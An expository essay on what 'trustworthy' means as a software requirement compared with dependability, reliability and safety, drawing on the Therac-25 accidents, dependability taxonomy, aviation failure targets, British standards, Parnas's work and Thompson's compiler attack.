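# Trustworthiness as a requirement on software, and how it differs from dependability and reliability

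## Faults, failures, reliability, safety and dependability

Trustworthiness, as a requirement on software, means that a program must deserve the reliance people place on it. Regulators, engineers and AI developers all require this, but they disagree about what would satisfy the requirement. Engineers who build aircraft controls, medical devices and reactor shutdown systems already had terms for what they wanted from a computer, mainly reliability, safety and dependability, which have narrower meanings in engineering than in ordinary speech. Whether "trustworthy" adds anything depends on how much these older terms already cover.

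The definitions used here come mostly from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the result of committee work on terminology that began in 1980. They are easiest to follow when applied to a real accident.

### From fault to failure

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what the software did in the last of these accidents, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In one position, the turntable put only a mirror in the beam's path, for a light that helped staff line up the patient. If the beam came on in this position, nothing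 would spread or weaken it properly.

Software was largely responsible for preventing this. While the operator prepared a treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold no number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. At Yakima the operator pressed the "set" button just when Class3 was zero, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path.

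Avižienis and colleagues divide such an event into three. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service: here, the beam. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure: here, the zero in Class3 while the turntable was in the wrong place, and then the missing warning flag that the skipped check would have set. A *fault* is the cause of the error: here, the instruction that added one to Class3 where it should have stored a fixed number. (The manufacturer's repair was to store a fixed number.)

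A fault does not always produce an error, and some errors never lead to a failure. On 255 passes out of 256 the fault was dormant. On the 256th it became active and produced an error, but if nobody pressed the button just then, the next pass replaced the zero with a one and the error disappeared without trace. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1994) describes the general case as a sequence of internal states in which something goes wrong early and shows on the outside only later. Engineers design fault-tolerant systems to detect and correct the error in that interval, before it affects the service. The failure of a component is also a fault in whatever contains it, so the program's failure was a fault in the machine, and the machine's failure was a fault in the hospital's treatment of a patient.

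Avižienis and colleagues call a fault the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so identifying one takes judgment, and people can disagree. One could blame the instruction that incremented Class3. Leveson and Turner thought the particular coding mistakes mattered less than the decision to build a machine that relied on software for its safety. They had some evidence for this, because the manufacturer corrected individual flaws as they came to light without making the machine safe.

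### The attributes of dependability

*Dependability* is the umbrella term for several properties that a user may want from a system. Rushby reports that Jean-Claude Laprie, a co-author of the 2004 paper, introduced it in 1985 because the field needed a general term and words such as "reliability" already had specialised technical meanings. Avižienis and colleagues place five attributes under it.

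| Attribute | Definition | In a radiotherapy machine |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The machine is working when the patient arrives |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | A treatment, once begun, runs correctly to its end |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | No patient receives a dangerous dose |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | Nobody tampers with the program or the stored prescriptions |
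| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Engineers can correct the program when they find a fault |

Security overlaps with this list because it combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. All of these properties are matters of degree. Some faults are unavoidable, so no system is totally available, reliable, safe or secure, and buyers and regulators have to specify how much of each they want.

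They also have to choose among the attributes, because these conflict. Suppose two programs each control 1,000 machines for 2,000 hours a year, a total of two million machine-hours per program. Program A fails once in a million hours, and each failure kills a patient. Program B fails once in a hundred hours, but every failure switches the beam off, and a restart takes six minutes.

A machine running program A has a 99.8 per cent chance of getting through the year without a failure. For program B, the chance is about two in a billion if failures arrive at random. A is far more reliable by any measure, but across all the machines in use, its failures kill two people a year, while B's stop treatment 20,000 times and kill nobody. B loses only six minutes in every hundred hours, which makes it available 99.9 per cent of the time, so it is highly available and safe despite being unreliable.

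The programs differ in the severity of their failures, which a failure rate does not measure. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure *minor* when its harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service, and *catastrophic* when the harm is orders of magnitude greater. A *fail-safe* system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor.

The Therac-25 shared a software fault with an earlier machine, the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses and tripped breakers on the Therac-20, sometimes three times in a week, and staff put up with it as a nuisance. The Therac-20 had independent hardware circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were inconsistent. The Therac-25 lacked these circuits, and the same fault killed two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986.

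Stopping is a solution only where a safe stopped state exists. A radiotherapy machine can switch off its beam, and a reactor can shut down. An airliner at cruising altitude has no safe stopped state, so loss of service from its flight controls is itself a catastrophe, and safety requires them to be highly reliable.

### Why software faults differ from wear

Engineers had reasons for treating reliability and safety as nearly the same thing. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective on the accidents, points out that designers of electromechanical systems could test them almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them. The remaining failures came from parts wearing out at random, so a machine whose parts seldom failed was more or less safe.

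Software faults are mistakes present from the first day and in every copy, because a program has no parts to wear out. Long-running software can degrade, for instance by failing to release memory, but that too comes from a fault in the design. The traditional remedy for wear is to install several identical components so that the working ones outvote one that breaks. This works if components break independently, which Rushby considers a reasonable assumption for physical faults in hardware, but three computers running the same program will all make the same mistake on the same input. Using separately written programs is the obvious answer, though Rushby considers the assumption of independence more questionable there.

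Chance in software failure comes mostly from the inputs that people and events supply to the program. The fault behind the Tyler deaths took effect when an operator entered a prescription, noticed a mistake and corrected it quickly. Different parts of the program read the entry at different moments, so a fast correction could leave the turntable set for one kind of treatment and the beam for another. The centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before this hurt anyone, and by then the operator had become quick at the keyboard. After the first fatal overdose, the manufacturer's engineers spent a day trying and failing to reproduce the problem. After the next one, the hospital's physicist reproduced it, but only once he had practised typing fast enough. In Chicago, the fuses blew when a new class of students arrived and began making unusual mistakes, then stopped blowing for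 months.

The failure rate of software depends on both the program and how it is used, so the rate may change when the users change, even if the code does not. Leveson similarly argues that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and that a program that was harmless in one machine may be lethal in another.

### Meeting the specification and failing anyway

If safety depends on the surroundings, someone has to write down what the software should achieve in them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) follows the software engineer Michael Jackson in separating requirements from specifications. A *requirement* describes a change the system should bring about in the world, such as the tumour receiving the prescribed dose. A *specification* describes how the system should behave to bring about that change, such as keeping the beam off unless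 the sensors indicate that the turntable is in its treatment position.

Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if certain assumptions about the environment hold. If a sensor reports the wrong position, the program can follow its specification perfectly and still burn the patient. If R is the requirement, S the specification and E the assumptions about the environment, the designers need to show that E and S together imply R. Bloomfield and Rushby think identifying E is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the whole process.

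*Verification* checks whether the system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether the requirements and the specification are the right ones. Usage varies. Bloomfield and Rushby count comparing the specification with the requirements as verification, while Avižienis and colleagues call any checking of the specification validation. In principle, verification can be perfectly accurate because it compares one definite description with another. Validation has no such guarantee because it compares a description with the world and with what people want from it.

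Avižienis and colleagues define failure by a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than by the written specification of that function. A service can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, which reveals a fault in the specification. Sometimes nobody recognises such a failure until its consequences appear, and people may dispute whether it was one.

The first Tyler accident included an apparent example. After the overdose, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", the category for low-priority problems. The operator could resume from a pause by pressing a single key. She was used to frequent interruptions, so she pressed it, and the beam came on again. The pause feature seems to have worked as its designers intended, but they were wrong about what it should do.

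Leveson believes that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Leveson and Turner had earlier described the Therac-25 accidents as unusual because coding errors contributed to them. Leveson's claim is the judgement of an experienced investigator, and neither article supports it with a count. If it is roughly right, a developer who carefully verifies a program may be addressing the less common cause of accidents.

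### Target figures and safety integrity levels

Regulators have to turn "rare" into a number. The most famous is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft manufacturers, traces it back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million hours for all such accidents together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

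10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was assumed for convenience. Bloomfield and Rushby reach about the same figure by reasoning that a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects one over the combined service life of all aircraft of a type. For a modern type, that is between 100 million and a billion flights of around 90 minutes each, which gives a rate of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

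The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Less severe conditions have looser limits, such as one in ten million hours for a "hazardous" failure condition, which might kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for a "major" one. Even when a condition meets its limit, the FAA also wants a design in which no single failure is catastrophic, and it will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

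For mistakes in complex software, the FAA accepts what it calls development assurance instead of such a calculation. This is a planned series of checks on requirements, design and implementation that becomes more rigorous with the severity of the possible consequences. One reason for this approach is that no feasible amount of testing alone could confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹. Leveson objects to assigning probabilities to software flaws at all, because in her experience managers take the resulting numbers to mean that an accident cannot occur.

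Other industries grade safety functions by *safety integrity level*, a term from IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The standard, as quoted in the book chapter *Integrity*, defines safety integrity as the probability that a system satisfactorily performs its specified safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period. There are four levels, and a higher level means a lower probability of failure. Failure is measured by how often it dangerously occurs for a system in continuous control, and by the probability of failure on each demand for a protection system that acts only when needed, such as a reactor shutdown system. If a protection system faces one demand a year and fails once in a thousand demands, operators should expect an unprotected emergency about once in a thousand years.

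The definition covers both random hardware failures and *systematic* failures, including those due to software. Engineers can usually quantify the hardware failures but usually not the systematic ones, so a level is less of a measurement than it appears to be. Avižienis and colleagues note that assessors sometimes grade a system by the methods its developers used and how they applied them.

"Integrity" here has little in common with the attribute of the same name in the table above. The chapter illustrates the difference with the "goto fail" bug, a mistake in an Apple operating-system update that broke an essential security function. Apple had authorised the update, so the alteration was not improper and the operating system kept its integrity as Avižienis and colleagues define it, even though it stopped doing something it was supposed to do.

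### Dependability and trust

Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. They offer the second as a criterion for deciding whether a system that sometimes fails is still dependable, but the two definitions do not obviously cover the same systems. A machine that fails rarely and mildly by luck, when nobody could have known that it would, might meet the second definition but not the first.

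Trust, in their vocabulary, is accepted dependence, which may be unthinking or even unwilling. The hospital at Yakima trusted its Therac-25 in this sense. The manufacturer modified the machine in September 1985 and wrote that, according to its analysis, this had reduced the hazard rate by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient developed strange burns that December, the staff did not believe the machine could be responsible and had no means of investigating further.

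A better machine would have spared that patient, but it would not, on its own, have given the staff better grounds for their belief. Avižienis and colleagues can reply that the word "justifiably" in their definition of dependability already covers such grounds, and they regard trustworthiness as essentially equivalent to dependability. Others want trustworthiness to cover more, which raises the question of what it adds once a system is reliable, safe and dependable.

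## The view that trustworthiness is dependability under another name

On one view, trustworthiness adds nothing to dependability, because engineers already called software that deserves reliance "dependable". The view goes back at least to 1992, when a reference book on the vocabulary of dependability, edited by Laprie, defined dependability as the "trustworthiness of a computer system" that justifies relying on its service. Deswarte and Powell quote this definition in *MAFTIA's Interpretation of the IFIP 10.4 Terminology*. IFIP Working Group 10.4, the international group of researchers behind much of this vocabulary, defines dependability in nearly the same words.

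If dependability is trustworthiness by definition, no system can have one without the other. But a buyer can learn from this definition only that the words are interchangeable, not what either one requires.

### The 2004 comparison

By 2004 several terms similar to dependability were in use. Avižienis and colleagues complained of "purportedly 'new' concepts to describe the same means, attributes, and threats", which they found unnecessarily confusing. To show how little the terms differed, they compared dependability with three of them. The comparison below follows the version in *Dependability and its Threats*, a talk by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell.

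| Concept | Goal | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Dependability | Service that people can justifiably trust; no failures more frequent or severe than is acceptable | Development faults, physical faults, and interaction faults such as input mistakes and attacks |
| High confidence | Behaviour with well-understood and predictable consequences | Internal and external threats, natural hazards, attacks by a well-funded adversary |
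| Survivability | Fulfilling a mission in a timely manner | Attacks, internal failures, accidents |
| Trustworthiness | Assurance that a system will perform as expected | Hostile attacks, environmental disruptions, human and operator errors |

They concluded that dependability, high confidence, survivability and trustworthiness have essentially equivalent goals and address similar threats. An earlier version of the comparison, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, left out high confidence and called the other three "three names for an essential property". It conceded one difference, which is that the definitions of survivability and trustworthiness list the threats, while the definition of dependability leaves them open, so an engineer can speak of dependability with respect to design faults alone.

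The table makes the goals look less alike than this suggests, because it describes survivability as something a system can do and trustworthiness as assurance, which people have about a system. But the table abridges the definition of trustworthiness from its source, *Trust in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 1999), a US National Research Council committee's report on networked systems such as the internet and the telephone network. The report's glossary defines trustworthiness as "assurance that a system deserves to be trusted", meaning that it will perform as expected despite disruptions, human error, hostile attacks, and errors in design and implementation.

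The full definition supports the case for equivalence. It is hard to see how a system could deserve trust without delivering service that people can justifiably trust. In the earlier comparison, trustworthiness also did not explicitly list internal faults, but the glossary mentions design and implementation errors, so that discrepancy disappears too.

The committee deliberately avoided the older terms. Separate professional communities had formed around correctness, availability and security, and the committee wanted a word without the "intellectual baggage of priorities" that came with those terms. Laprie had promoted "dependability" for much the same reason, so the complaint that "trustworthiness" is just a new name could also have been made about his term.

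Schneider and the committee wanted a trustworthy system to behave as expected and also to "reinforce the belief" that it will continue to do so. The second requirement has no obvious place in the taxonomy. A defender of the equivalence can reply that reinforcing the belief is desirable only when the belief is warranted. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, for example, reinforced its customers' belief in the machine, and they would have been better off without that belief. If warrant is what matters, the word "justifiably" in the definition of dependability already covers it.

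### Textbooks and the five facets

Software engineering students are taught to equate dependability with trustworthiness. Sommerville, Dewsbury and colleagues (2004) write in *Dependability and Trust in Organisational and Domestic Computer Systems* that a system's dependability "equates to its trustworthiness". The tenth edition of Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* uses the slightly weaker "reflects" in its section *Dependability properties*. Both describe trustworthiness as the degree of a user's confidence that the system will operate as expected and not fail in normal use.

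Taken literally, this explanation describes trust rather than trustworthiness. The staff at Yakima were very confident in their Therac-25, but their confidence did not make the machine more trustworthy. Sommerville and colleagues nearly correct this problem when they add that a trustworthy system has the potential to win trust, but that its provenance and the user's past experience also affect whether it does. In their example, internet banking customers preferred banks they had heard of to new entrants because of reputation rather than technology.

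They also limit the equation of trustworthiness with dependability to systems inside organisations, where trained staff follow set procedures and cannot choose a different program. For systems in the home, or any that people are free to ignore, they want to add fitness for purpose and adaptability to the usual list of dependability attributes.

A similar view became a published standard in Britain. PAS 754, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) issued in 2014 as *Software Trustworthiness. Governance and management. Specification*, divides trustworthiness into safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security. In 2018 BSI followed it with BS 10754-1, *Information technology. Systems trustworthiness*, which keeps these five "facets" and extends them from software to whole systems and services. The Trustworthy Software Foundation explains in *What is Trustworthy Software?* that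 all software needs the five facets, but how much it needs depends on how critical the software is and how people use it. This is close to the idea of acceptable failure in the dependability literature.

Four of the facets are familiar from that literature. Resilience is the exception, but Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* found that people in computing mostly used the word as a synonym for fault tolerance. He proposed keeping it for the persistence of dependability through changes, such as a new version of the software, new hardware or a new kind of threat. If BSI uses the word in a similar sense, resilience is dependability over time and adds no separate property.

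Other lists fit this view less well. *Trustworthy software systems* (2006), a discussion of terminology from a graduate school on the subject, builds on the work of Avižienis and colleagues but counts performance and privacy as part of trustworthiness. Avižienis and colleagues treat performance as a separate property alongside dependability. A program that always gives the right answer, but more slowly than its users would like, could therefore be fully dependable but not fully trustworthy. A defender of the view would probably reply that this is a disagreement about how to classify the speed requirement, since the buyer has to state it in either case.

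### What the word would mean in a contract

If a hospital's contract requires a radiotherapy machine's software to be "trustworthy", and the word means "dependable", the clause leaves most of the requirement unstated. Avižienis and colleagues want a specification to state how frequent and how severe failures may be, for which classes of faults, and in what environment. The specification can omit any attribute of dependability that the application does not need.

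With the blanks filled in, the clause might allow at most one dangerous overdose in ten million treatments and require the machine to be ready for 99 per cent of scheduled hours. It might state that, in a clinic with trained staff, these limits cover failures caused by programming mistakes, typing errors and intruders on the hospital network. If the view is right, the hospital could then delete the word "trustworthy" without changing what the clause requires.

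The contract also affects what else the hospital or the machine's designer must provide. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and observe that whoever trusts a component in this sense need not provide means of tolerating its failures. They treat the lack of such means as a measure of trust. By that measure, the designers of the Therac-25 trusted their software a great deal when they left out the independent hardware circuits.

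A hospital that cited the British standard would instead be asking for a way of managing the work. As BSI describes the 2014 version, an organisation first sets up governance for any software that has to be trustworthy. It then assesses the risks by considering what needs protection, what might go wrong and how the software is vulnerable. It applies personnel, physical, procedural and technical controls, and checks that people have carried out these decisions. The 2018 standard adds a framework for finding relevant good practice in fields such as functional safety and information security.

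BSI presents the standard as an approach that any organisation can adapt to any software, so it can hardly set an acceptable rate of overdoses. If nobody had written that rate down, a supplier might follow the process conscientiously and still deliver a machine that the hospital would have rejected. The hospital can use the standard to check whether a supplier has thought about all five facets, but it would still need its own figures.

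BSI listed BS 10754-1, a specification for managing trustworthiness, as current in 2026, but it is the only published part of a planned series. A draft of BS 10754-0, an overview of concepts, appeared in May 2023, and BSI's committee ICT/3 gives July 2025 as the start of comment resolution. A part on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system has some critical property, in this case trustworthiness, is still only a proposal.

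### The gap between the two definitions

The claim that trustworthiness is equivalent to dependability is harder to assess because Avižienis and colleagues define dependability twice, first as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted, and then as the ability to keep failures acceptably rare and mild. If a system can meet the second definition without meeting the first, trustworthiness cannot be equivalent to both.

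An example of such a system is a program that is good but that nobody has grounds to trust. A system that has only been lucky does not qualify. The Therac-25 at Tyler treated more than 500 patients before it hurt anyone, but it never had the *ability* to avoid overdoses, so it failed both definitions from the start.

Suppose the operator of a reactor will accept one failure in a thousand demands from a shutdown program. The program it buys has a true failure rate of one in ten thousand. But the supplier kept no design records and ran no tests, and the program has faced only ten demands, all of which it handled correctly. A program that failed on one demand in ten would have a 35 per cent chance of doing as well (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The operator would therefore not be justified in trusting the program, even though it meets the second definition with a tenfold margin.

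Suppose an independent laboratory then spends a year inspecting and testing the program and finds strong evidence that it is sound. Under the first definition, the program seems to have become dependable during that year, but under the second it is as dependable as before, because the code has not changed.

One of several ways to defend the view is to read "can justifiably be trusted" as meaning that an investigation *would* justify trust, whether or not anyone has carried it out. The untested program then meets the first definition. This keeps trustworthiness and dependability equivalent, but it doesn't help the operator, who still cannot tell this program from the terrible one.

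A more helpful reply is that the second definition was meant to be used with the first. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis and colleagues say it complements the first by supplying a criterion for whether the delivered service can be trusted. Laprie later joined the two in one sentence, which defines dependability as the delivery of service that people can justifiably trust, and "thus" the avoidance of unacceptable failures. On this reading, the untested program is not dependable, because a dependable system has to satisfy both parts.

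The inference marked by "thus" is too strong, because people can have good grounds for trust and still be wrong. The laboratory might have based its tests on a reasonable but mistaken picture of the emergencies the reactor would face. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They think that checking an assessor's assumptions precisely against reality would take far more knowledge than anyone can usually obtain, and that the specifications used in the assessment probably contain faults too.

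Their framework at least includes evidence. Fault prevention and fault tolerance are meant to make a system able to deliver a trustworthy service, while fault removal and fault forecasting are meant to give people confidence in that ability. Gathering grounds for trust is thus already part of dependability engineering, and the computer scientist Daniel Jackson goes further, arguing that dependability itself requires evidence.

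This is a good defence of the equivalence, but it works only for people who count the grounds for trust as part of dependability. For an engineer who takes "dependable" to mean only that failures are acceptably rare and mild, "trustworthy" adds those grounds.

### Whether attacks make a difference

Malicious attack might seem to separate trustworthiness from dependability more clearly. The National Research Council committee included hostile attacks in its definition of trustworthiness, although in 1999 it did not yet consider them a significant source of disruption. Some older definitions of dependability did not cover attacks. Avižienis and colleagues quote an international standard, with roots in telephone engineering, that treated dependability as availability plus the factors that influence it, such as reliability and maintenance. Compared with that standard, requiring software to withstand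 attackers is clearly new.

But dependability researchers had changed their own concept before the committee wrote. Some were studying defences against intruders by the mid-1980s, and Laprie's 1992 book included deliberate attacks among the faults. In the 2004 taxonomy, an attack is a malicious external fault that can do harm only by exploiting a vulnerability, which is an internal fault. Some defences, such as splitting information into fragments and scattering them across several machines, protect against both intrusions and physical faults.

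Schneider and the committee had a more technical reason for distinguishing the two. Accidental failures are often independent of one another, while attacks may be correlated. Suppose three computers vote on each result, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. But an attacker who has found a way into one may be able to use it on all three, and then the vote gives no protection. The committee also warned that extra copies can increase a system's exposure to attack. If each computer stores the same secret, and an intruder has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking into each, keeping three copies instead of one roughly triples the chance of a leak.

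Failures can be correlated without an attacker, though. Copies of one program contain the same faults and can fail together, and the taxonomy already covers such common-mode failures.

The more important change is that an attacker chooses the inputs. A program that fails on one input in a billion and receives a thousand inputs a day would fail about once in 2,700 years in ordinary use, if the inputs arrived at random. An attacker who discovers the fatal input can send it immediately and repeatedly. The failure rate then depends on the skill and motives of people the supplier doesn't know.

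Past attacks are a poor guide to that rate. In tests cited by the committee, the US Defense Information Systems Agency attacked military computers, and staff detected and reported only about one attack in 150. Avižienis and colleagues accept that there is no agreed basis in probability theory for evaluating security against deliberate faults. They say the same of safety against accidental mistakes in development, so the problem is not unique to attacks.

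The need to resist attack therefore distinguishes trustworthiness from dependability as the telephone engineers used the term, but not from dependability as the 2004 taxonomy defines it. Attacks do make the taxonomy's second definition much harder to apply, because a buyer cannot check that failures are acceptably rare when nobody can estimate how often they will happen. A buyer worried about attackers has to rely more on the first definition, and on whatever grounds for trust the supplier can produce.

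## The view that trustworthiness is justified confidence

On this view, good grounds for trust are more than a low failure rate, so the two need separate terms. Reliability describes how often software fails, and trustworthiness describes what people are entitled to believe about it. *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) treated them as separate matters and called the methods for testing them controversial. The definitions given here come not from that article but from later lectures by David Parnas, a software engineer who worked on inspecting nuclear plant software.

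### Correct, reliable and trustworthy

Parnas (2003), in *Documentation Based Software Testing*, proposes three measures of a program's quality: correctness, reliability and trustworthiness. Software is correct if it always meets its specification. Reliability is the probability that it will work as specified, on each run or over some period. Trustworthiness depends on the probability that catastrophic flaws remain in the program. Parnas thinks buyers rarely need correctness and observes that they often accept unreliable systems, but he writes that "we do not use systems that we dare not trust".

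Suppose a factory buys a program to control a stamping press. The program has stamped two million panels without a mistake, so it is highly reliable. A light sensor should stop the press if a worker's hand is in the way, but nobody has yet reached in just as a stroke was starting. The code is tangled, and no outsider has read it. It may contain a flaw that would let the press crush a hand, and because the factory has no good reason to think otherwise, the program is not trustworthy.

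Another program needlessly halts the press ten times a shift. But only 200 lines of its code can start a stroke or keep one going, and independent engineers have checked them all and found no way for the press to move while the sensor detects a hand. This program is unreliable, but the factory has good reason to believe it will not injure anyone.

The contrast resembles the one between reliability and safety, except that a program can be safe without anybody having checked it.

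Parnas believes testing alone cannot establish trustworthiness unless the program has very few possible states. He recommends precise documentation and systematic inspection. In *Document Driven Testing and Inspection* (2005) he complains that reviewers find it easier to say "OK" than to look for subtle errors. He would have them list the cases in which the program should report an error and then explain why there can be no others. The explanation gives the reviewer a reason for confidence, and other people can check it.

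### What the probability of a flaw means

A finished program either contains a catastrophic flaw or it doesn't, so it is not obvious what the "probability" of a flaw means. It could be a frequency, such as five programs with a catastrophic flaw in every hundred that a company builds in the same way. Or it could be how strongly an assessor should believe that this particular program contains one. Zhao (2016), in *On the probability of perfection of Software-Based systems*, distinguishes objective probability from subjective confidence in this way. The factory is buying one program, so it needs the assessor's belief, although the company's record would be good evidence for that belief.

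Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) draw a similar line between the failure rate that an expert claims for a system and the expert's confidence in the claim. Both numbers matter. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a shutdown system fails at most once in a thousand demands. In the worst case, the system fails exactly that often if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

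0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

or about one in 91, eleven times worse than the claim. If the expert claimed one failure in a million demands with the same confidence, the result would still be about one in a hundred. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent would do much more, bringing the original figure down to about one in 500. The worst case is very pessimistic, since an expert who is wrong is seldom that wrong, but it shows why a buyer may care more about better grounds for a claim than about a more impressive claim.

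### The Trusted Software Methodology

In June 1985, Parnas resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to defend against ballistic missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* gives his reasons for believing that its software would not be trustworthy. Nobody could test such a system in a real attack before relying on it, so its buyers could not wait for a record of reliable service.

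Four years later, organisations that included the US National Security Agency and AT&T Bell Laboratories began looking for a way to measure and improve trustworthiness, at first mainly for missile defence. They called the result the Trusted Software Methodology. Amoroso, Taylor and colleagues (1994), in *A Process-Oriented Methodology for Assessing and Improving Software Trustworthiness*, report that it took nearly six months of debate to agree on a definition. A government standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, had accustomed many engineers to think of trustworthiness as security alone. Parnas and others, by this account, used the word for reducing the likelihood of errors through better testing, reviews and inspections, and rarely mentioned security. (Parnas did so later: his 2003 lecture recommends trustworthiness as a measure where users may be hostile, because statistics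 then mean little.)

The group wanted to cover both sabotage and honest mistakes, so it defined the trustworthiness of software broadly, as the "degree of confidence that exists" that the software meets a set of requirements. Someone has to choose whether that set includes everything the software should do or only the critical part.

To assess this confidence, the group drew up 44 "trust principles", each a requirement on how people develop software. It took them from established practice and deliberately left out new ideas. At least two qualified developers must take part in any change, and at least two people must thoroughly understand each component. An independent group must be responsible for the tests. One principle requires measuring reliability, and others require formal proofs, intrusion detection on the developers' computers, and a delivery method that protects the software from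 tampering.

Six classes, from T0 to T5, record how far a project complies with the principles. A T5 project meets all of them. T0 means that the number met is unknown, so a program without records is T0 whether it is excellent or terrible. The lower classes deal with common problems such as mixed-up versions and unauthorised logins, and the higher ones with harder problems such as a developer who plants malicious code. The group placed ordinary practice in the middle of the scale. Users told the group that they usually had to settle for a lower class than they needed because they lacked money.

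In one trial, GE Aerospace rebuilt an existing program of about 10,000 lines to class T3. The team spent about twice as long as usual analysing requirements, but much less time on coding and testing, and found only two minor errors when it tested the subsystems. The planned comparison with the original version was less useful than hoped because the original developers had worked part-time over three years. Amoroso and colleagues also estimate that T3 could cut later maintenance by as much as 40 per cent. The cost model behind that figure did not include the trust principles, so they had to enter their own estimates of the principles' effects.

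Perhaps their strongest evidence, in their view, is that organisations adopted the methodology voluntarily. This suggests managers found it useful, but it is weak evidence that T4 software fails less often or less seriously than T2 software. The two trials were too small to settle the question.

### Thompson's compiler attack

When judging software, the group gave more weight to the development process than to the finished product. To explain why, it used the example of an attack that Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

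A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people write and read, into the object code that the machine runs. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. An inspector who reads the password program's source code will find nothing wrong, because the secret is visible only in the compiler's source code.

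The attacker can also hide the change to the compiler. People often use an existing compiler to translate the source code of its next version. So the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the translation. After translating this version once, the attacker restores the compiler's original source code. Anyone who translates that source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler. Inspectors can read every line of source code for both programs without finding the attack.

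Amoroso and colleagues conclude that direct examination would probably miss such a flaw. They add that inspectors often read the source code without checking that it corresponds to the object code, and that flaws can still enter after a clean inspection, during copying, delivery or maintenance. Judging the process also makes developers responsible for demonstrating trustworthiness, instead of leaving evaluators to find flaws.

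Thompson's attack is a strong argument against relying on source code alone, but a weaker one for relying on process. Object code is also part of the product, and an inspector could examine it directly, though with much more effort. Controls on a company's own developers would not help if the compiler came from outside and already contained the attack. Under the methodology's principle for choosing tools, developers consider whether a tool's source code is available, but this compiler's source code would show no sign of the attack.

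The division between process and product is also less sharp than it sounds, because many of the 44 principles require people to review, test or verify the code. An evaluator looks for evidence that they did this properly, which affects the rating more than what they learned about the program.

### Direct evidence about the product

In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), Daniel Jackson wants developers to show that a particular system has the properties that matter. He uses "dependable" for roughly what others in this section call trustworthy. He argues that to depend on a system is to trust it, and that a rational person does this only with evidence that the benefits far outweigh the risks. A system that never fails is therefore not dependable if nobody has evidence that it will not fail, just as a file from an unknown website is not safe just because it happens not to contain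 a virus.

Ordinary speech only partly supports Jackson's usage. Someone who scans the file and finds nothing may well say that it was safe all along. But people have to decide whether to open the file before they know whether it is harmful, when a harmless file and a harmful one look the same. Buyers and regulators also have to decide before they know, so Jackson's usage suits them. An accident investigator, who looks back, may have more use for a word that describes what the system was actually like.

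Jackson objects to process evidence because hardly anyone has measured what the processes achieve. American road safety officials record about 40,000 fatal accidents a year, and researchers can use these records to relate car design to the risk of driving. When he wrote, the software industry had no comparable data. The main American standard for aircraft software required an extremely expensive kind of test coverage, though studies had not yet established its benefits. In Panama in 2001, a radiotherapy machine gave patients fatal overdoses even though the US Food and Drug Administration had certified it.

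His article builds on *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study by a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. The committee called claims of extraordinary dependability based on process alone "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It regarded software as "guilty until proven innocent" and placed the burden of proof on the developer.

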